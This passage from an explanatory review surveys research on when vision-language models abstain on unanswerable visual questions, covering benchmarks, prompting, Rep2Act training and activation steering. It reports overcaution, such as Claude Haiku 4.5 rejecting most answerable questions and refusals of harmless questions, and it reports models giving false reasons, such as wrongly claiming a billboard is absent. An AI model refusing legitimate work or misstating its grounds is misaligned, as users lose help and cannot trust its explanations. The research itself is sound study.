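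GPT-5's confidence ratings also reflected its reliability better than its ordinary replies did. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. On the document questions, this raised correct abstention from 2.0% to 58.6%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 62.9% to 61.7%. They chose the cut-off of 3 using the test results, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

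Having a second model check each answer was less selective. When Claude checked its own answers to the exam questions, correct abstention reached 82.9%, but the published rates imply that it also declined about half of the answerable questions. With the warning alone, it declined about 5% of them.

Madhusudhan and colleagues then looked at which changes to the evidence made Claude abstain. For this comparison, Claude received the warning and reasoned step by step.

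| Questions | What the researchers changed | Claude abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | Rewrote the question to ask for something the image can't show | 78.5% |
| Exam | Made the question ambiguous or contradictory | 45.8% |
| Exam | Blurred, darkened or partly blocked the image | 43.3% |
| Exam | Masked or cropped the image | 26.2% |
| Document | Hid or erased the relevant evidence | 86.4% |
| Document | Corrupted numbers or tables | 71.4% |
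| Document | Moved the question to a period the document doesn't cover | 64.8% |
| Document | Added a caption that contradicts the document | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. The exam results complicate this summary, because Claude abstained least when part of the image was missing altogether. Their fuller explanation is that models abstain when the gap is obvious. A hidden page is plainly missing, but a cropped diagram still looks like a diagram, which can lead the model to work from what is left.

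The low figure for contradictory captions may not indicate a failure. The correct evidence was still in the document, so a model could reasonably ignore the false caption and answer from the rest. The figures for the smaller categories are imprecise, since the smallest has only 48 questions, and the table covers only one model in one setting. The rates for exam and document questions aren't comparable, because Claude abstained much more often on the documents overall.

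### Checking benchmarks for giveaways

Altering an image can leave traces that have nothing to do with the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested for this by training classifiers on a model's activations when the model received only the question (with any answer options) or only the image. The paper applied the test to three existing benchmarks and its own new benchmark, VAD-R.

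| Benchmark | Accuracy from question alone | Accuracy from image alone | Most predictable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% | 99.8% (question alone) |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% | 99.7% (image alone) |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% | 61.5% (question alone) |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 47.6% | 50.0% (question alone) |

The worst case for images was a part of TUBench with blanked-out table cells, which a classifier could spot without knowing the question. In MM-UPD, removing the correct option or using standard templates left patterns in the text. UNK-VQA has no such problem with wording overall, since always giving the more common label would be right about 54% of the time.

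VAD-R uses unedited photographs instead. To build it, He and Chen had a language model write about 30,000 questions, then discarded those whose answerability a question-only classifier could easily predict. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions with their photographs and kept 926. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the benchmark to 1,852 questions, of which 300 form the test set. A human expert confirmed 93 of 100 sampled labels.

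In about half of the unanswerable questions, the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44% something hides it or it is not visible. For example, one question asks for the number on a distant blue billboard that is in the photograph but unreadable. Most of VAD-R therefore tests the hard cases, in which the image shows something relevant but not enough to answer the question.

### Answering directly and judging answerability

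He and Chen tested models on each question in two ways. In one, the model received only the photograph and the question. In the other, it had to say, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The table shows results for eight open models, three closed ones and four individual models.

| Model | Answerable: answered directly | Unanswerable: abstained when answering directly | Answerable: judged answerable | Unanswerable: judged unanswerable |
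|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, average | 100.0% | 11.4% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Closed models, average | 98.0% | 16.3% | 68.4% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 13.3% | 81.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.4% | 22.5% | 76.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7% | 14.6% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0% | 11.9% | 90.1% | 89.4% |

The models recognised most of the unanswerable questions when asked to judge whether they could be answered, but answered nearly all of them when asked directly. Counting was especially difficult, and no untrained model abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Several Qwen models, however, abstained on about two thirds or more of the unanswerable questions about location.

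The columns for answerable questions show that part of this gap is a change in the threshold for answering. When asked directly, the open models answered every answerable question, but they judged only 77.2% of them answerable. For the closed models, the share fell from 98.0% to 68.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than 60% of the answerable questions, so its 98.7% on the unanswerable ones is weak evidence of how well it reads photographs. The wording of the judging prompt could also make a model more cautious, because it includes "no" as an explicit option and sets the standard at what a viewer could "reliably" answer.

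A shift in threshold explains only part of the change in some models. By the formulas given earlier, Gemini's criterion moved from about −1.3 to +0.6, a large shift towards caution, but its sensitivity also rose, from about 1.2 to 2.6. Claude's sensitivity rose from 0.8 to 1.9. These estimates are rough, because the two models declined only four or five answerable questions when answering directly. But they suggest that asking about answerability also makes some models better at comparing the question with the image.

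The high rates for judging are probably too high as well. VAD-R was built using Qwen3.6-27B as a filter, which kept only the unanswerable questions that the model was confident about. The same model then recognised 96.7% of them when tested. Removing the questions it found hard to judge may have made the test easier for similar models too.

### The same direction under both prompts

He and Chen then compared the models' activations on answerable and unanswerable questions. For each prompt, they averaged the last-token activations for each kind of question and computed the direction between the two averages. In both models they examined, the separation was clearest in the later layers.

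The direction found under the judging prompt also separated the two kinds of question when the model was about to answer directly. At layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 36 layers, its AUROC was 0.900, compared with 0.920 under the judging prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures at layer 22 were 0.940 and 0.945. The information was therefore available before the model began an answer it shouldn't give.

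This is better evidence of a representation-action gap than most text experiments provide, because the wording of the questions contained so few cues. The check on wording could have been stronger, though. He and Chen trained that classifier on subsets of the 300 test questions but estimated the directions from 1,226 questions, so the classifier may have missed some faint cues.

A gap like this can arise even if the model's reply makes full use of the signal in its activations. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.8 (√2 × z(0.90)). If the model used this signal fully, but with a threshold so low that it declined only one answerable question in 300, it would abstain on only about 18% of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained on 13.3%, so a very low threshold could explain most of its failure. Its sensitivity when judging was about 1.4, so there is no sign that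 the judging prompt helped it use the signal better.

He and Chen suspect that training on helpful replies pushes models towards answering, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. The reward models' bias against doubt would also push models towards answering.

### Turning the signal into a decision

If the model's activations already contain the signal, training might make the reply depend on it. He and Chen first tried adding a simple *alignment loss* while the model learned from examples when to answer and when to abstain. This loss pulled the model's activations under the direct prompt towards where they would have been under the judging prompt, measured along the answerability direction.

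The loss raised accuracy at choosing between answering and abstaining only from 76.67% to 77.33%, a difference of two questions out of 300. It controls a score inside the model but affects the choice of the next token only indirectly. Changing the prompt also moved the average activations about nine times as far in other directions as along the answerability direction (91.1 against 10.3), and the loss did not account for that movement.

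The paper's main method, Rep2Act, makes the decision whether to answer an explicit part of the reply. The model first writes a *routing token*, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then an explanation, then its answer or abstention. The choice of token depends on both the model's own logits for A and U and a small classifier that reads the model's later layers. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Rep2Act averages the two probabilities of A and picks A if the average is at least 50%.

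One part of the training widens the difference between the two logits:

loss = max(0, 1 − s × (v_A − v_U)),

where v_A and v_U are the logits, and s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. Suppose A leads U by 0.4. The loss is 0.6 if the question is answerable, because the lead is in the right direction but too small, and 1.4 if it is unanswerable. The loss reaches zero only when the correct token leads by at least 1.

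A second loss trains the rest of the reply to follow the routing token. Training places the correct explanation and answer after both the right token and the wrong one, and makes them more probable after the right one. With the first loss alone, 11% of replies contradicted their routing token, for example by writing U and then answering. With both losses, fewer than 1% did.

Rep2Act raised accuracy from 56.7% to 86.3% in the smaller model and from 59.3% to 88.7% in the larger one. With Rep2Act, the smaller model answered 86.7% of answerable questions and abstained on 86.0% of unanswerable ones. Ordinary fine-tuning with the routing token reached 76.7% accuracy, and fine-tuning on detailed replies without it reached 77.7%, so the token alone contributed little. The remaining gain came from the additional losses and the classifier. Accuracy on three ordinary image benchmarks changed by less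 than one point.

The improvement carried over poorly to other benchmarks. On TUBench, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.8%, and on UNK-VQA from 50.6% to 55.4%. Calling every UNK-VQA question unanswerable would have scored about 54%. He and Chen also report that Rep2Act slightly beat GPT-4o on TUBench's own measure, F1, averaging 53.3% against 52.2%. F1 combines how many unanswerable questions a model catches with how often its abstentions are right, and a model that always abstained would score about 65%. Rep2Act seems to have learned mostly about the kinds of evidence gap in its training data.

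### What changes how often a model refuses

Training and prompting can also make a model refuse more often without making it better at detecting what is missing. Suresh and colleagues studied this in InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 900 questions about 176 images from MoHoBench, a benchmark containing only unanswerable visual questions. Some questions have a false premise, some need context that the image lacks, some are subjective, and some describe their subject too vaguely.

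Each question came with one of three instructions, placed before or after it. The evidence instruction told the model to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction told it to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without giving a reason. The safety instruction told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally, and all the questions were harmless.

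| Instruction | InternVL3-2B refused | InternVL3-8B refused | Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence, before question | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence, after question | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| General, before question | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General, after question | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
| Safety, before question | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
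| Safety, after question | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |

The smallest model refused most often when the instruction didn't mention evidence. Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised them by 15 in Qwen. The image and question were the same each time, so none of these differences can come from better evidence.

Overall rates also hide many changes in individual replies. Placing the safety instruction before the question lowered Qwen's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but nearly 22% of its replies changed category, such as from an answer to a refusal.

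A model may cite missing evidence when it refuses without having detected that the evidence is missing. With the safety instruction, InternVL3-2B's refusals citing a lack of evidence in the image rose from 77 to 144, although the instruction gave it no reason to check for missing evidence. Only 12 refusals cited safety. The instruction may have made the model more likely to refuse in general, with missing evidence as the most natural reason to give.

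The reason a model gives for abstaining can also be false. He and Chen applied the method from *The First to Know*, described earlier, in which a classifier detects an unanswerable question and a program starts the reply with an apology. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.3% of the time. But only 26.0% of its replies gave a right answer or correctly explained what was missing, compared with 30.0% without the method. On the billboard question, the model falsely claimed that the photograph contained no blue billboard.

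### Training that produces refusals and answers together

Suresh and colleagues also compared four kinds of training on 10,000 examples: fine-tuning on examples, DPO, ORPO and SimPO. ORPO combines imitation of good replies with a preference between replies, and SimPO learns from preferences without comparing the model with its starting version. The last column gives the highest share of replies that both refused and tried to answer, found in any model, with or without the evidence instruction.

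| Training | InternVL3-2B refused | InternVL3-8B refused | Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused | Highest share of mixed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% | 5.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% | 30.8% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% | 33.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 7.9% |

The two methods that include direct imitation had large effects in every model. The preference-only methods did much less, apart from DPO in Qwen.

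Mixed replies make the high refusal rates less impressive. After ORPO, InternVL3-2B refused 755 of the 900 questions, but 299 of its replies were mixed. If the 755 refusals include all 299 mixed replies, only 456 questions (about 51%) received a clean refusal.

To check for needless refusals, Suresh and colleagues also asked each trained model to explain what was in each of the 176 images, and none refused. Scores on MMMU changed by about 2 points at most. These checks show that the models didn't simply learn to refuse everything. But VAD-R's answerable questions are much harder to tell apart from unanswerable ones than a request to describe an image is, so we can't tell from these results how much of the increase came from the models getting better at recognising missing evidence.

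### Steering towards refusal

The same limit applies to Suresh and colleagues' steering experiment. They averaged a model's activations separately over questions it had refused and questions it had answered, then added the difference between the two averages to its activations while it wrote its reply. Both groups contained only unanswerable questions, so the difference reflects what makes the model refuse some of them and answer others. That may not be what separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

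Steering raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by between 1.1 and 15.1 percentage points. Random directions of the same size and directions from shuffled labels didn't clearly increase refusals in the conditions where the researchers tested them. Between 43% and 82% of the refusals that steering added cited missing evidence, depending on the model and instruction. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image. The steering results show that the direction affects refusals, but not that the models normally use it to judge the evidence.

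Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steered individual features from a sparse autoencoder instead of one broad direction. They gave LLaVA 1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about images with "Unanswerable" as an option. They then found the three features most associated with correct abstentions and the three most associated with correct answers. To steer the model, they strengthened the first three and weakened the others.

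The strength of the steering depends on how active the abstention features already are. If u is their average activity on a question, the program multiplies the steering by

g = σ((u − τ)/T),

where τ is halfway between the typical values for abstentions and answers, and T is a quarter of the distance between them. On a question with the typical value for an abstention, g is about 0.88, and with the typical value for an answer, it is about 0.12. Steering therefore mostly reinforces a leaning that the model already has. Because Hasanov and colleagues selected the features from questions on which the model had chosen "Unanswerable", the features may reflect that choice as much as any recognition of missing evidence.

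On UNK-VQA, steering raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, an average that is low if either figure is low, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Most of this gain was possible without special features. Adding a constant of 2 to the logit of the "Unanswerable" option, which is equivalent to a stricter threshold for answering, gave 38.0. Hasanov and colleagues' main comparison used a constant of 1, which gave only 36.3.

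MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and a model succeeds only if it gets both right. The results depended on what made the question unanswerable:

| Why the question is unanswerable | No steering | Told to abstain if unanswerable | Best confidence filter | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 30.2% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
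| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |

Steering did best only in the last row. That row is also the most relevant to visual evidence, because He and Chen's question-only classifier did no better than chance there, while it identified at least 98% of the cases in the first two rows. When the correct option is missing, the image may well show the answer, so the model has to check the list of options rather than notice that visual evidence is missing.

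Hasanov and colleagues also applied the method to text, using Qwen3.5-2B. They used unsolvable maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* to find new features, so the experiment shows that the method works on text, but not that features found with images carry over to it. Across three other sets of maths problems, correct abstention rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. The harmonic mean of the two final rates was 77.6, slightly above the best confidence filter's 76.1.

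Steering lowered the harmonic mean from 61.1 to 59.9 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions that the text-model circuit classifier also had trouble with. Hasanov and colleagues read the features at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They suggest that the features capture flaws already apparent by then, whereas a missing link between documents becomes apparent only as the model combines the documents.
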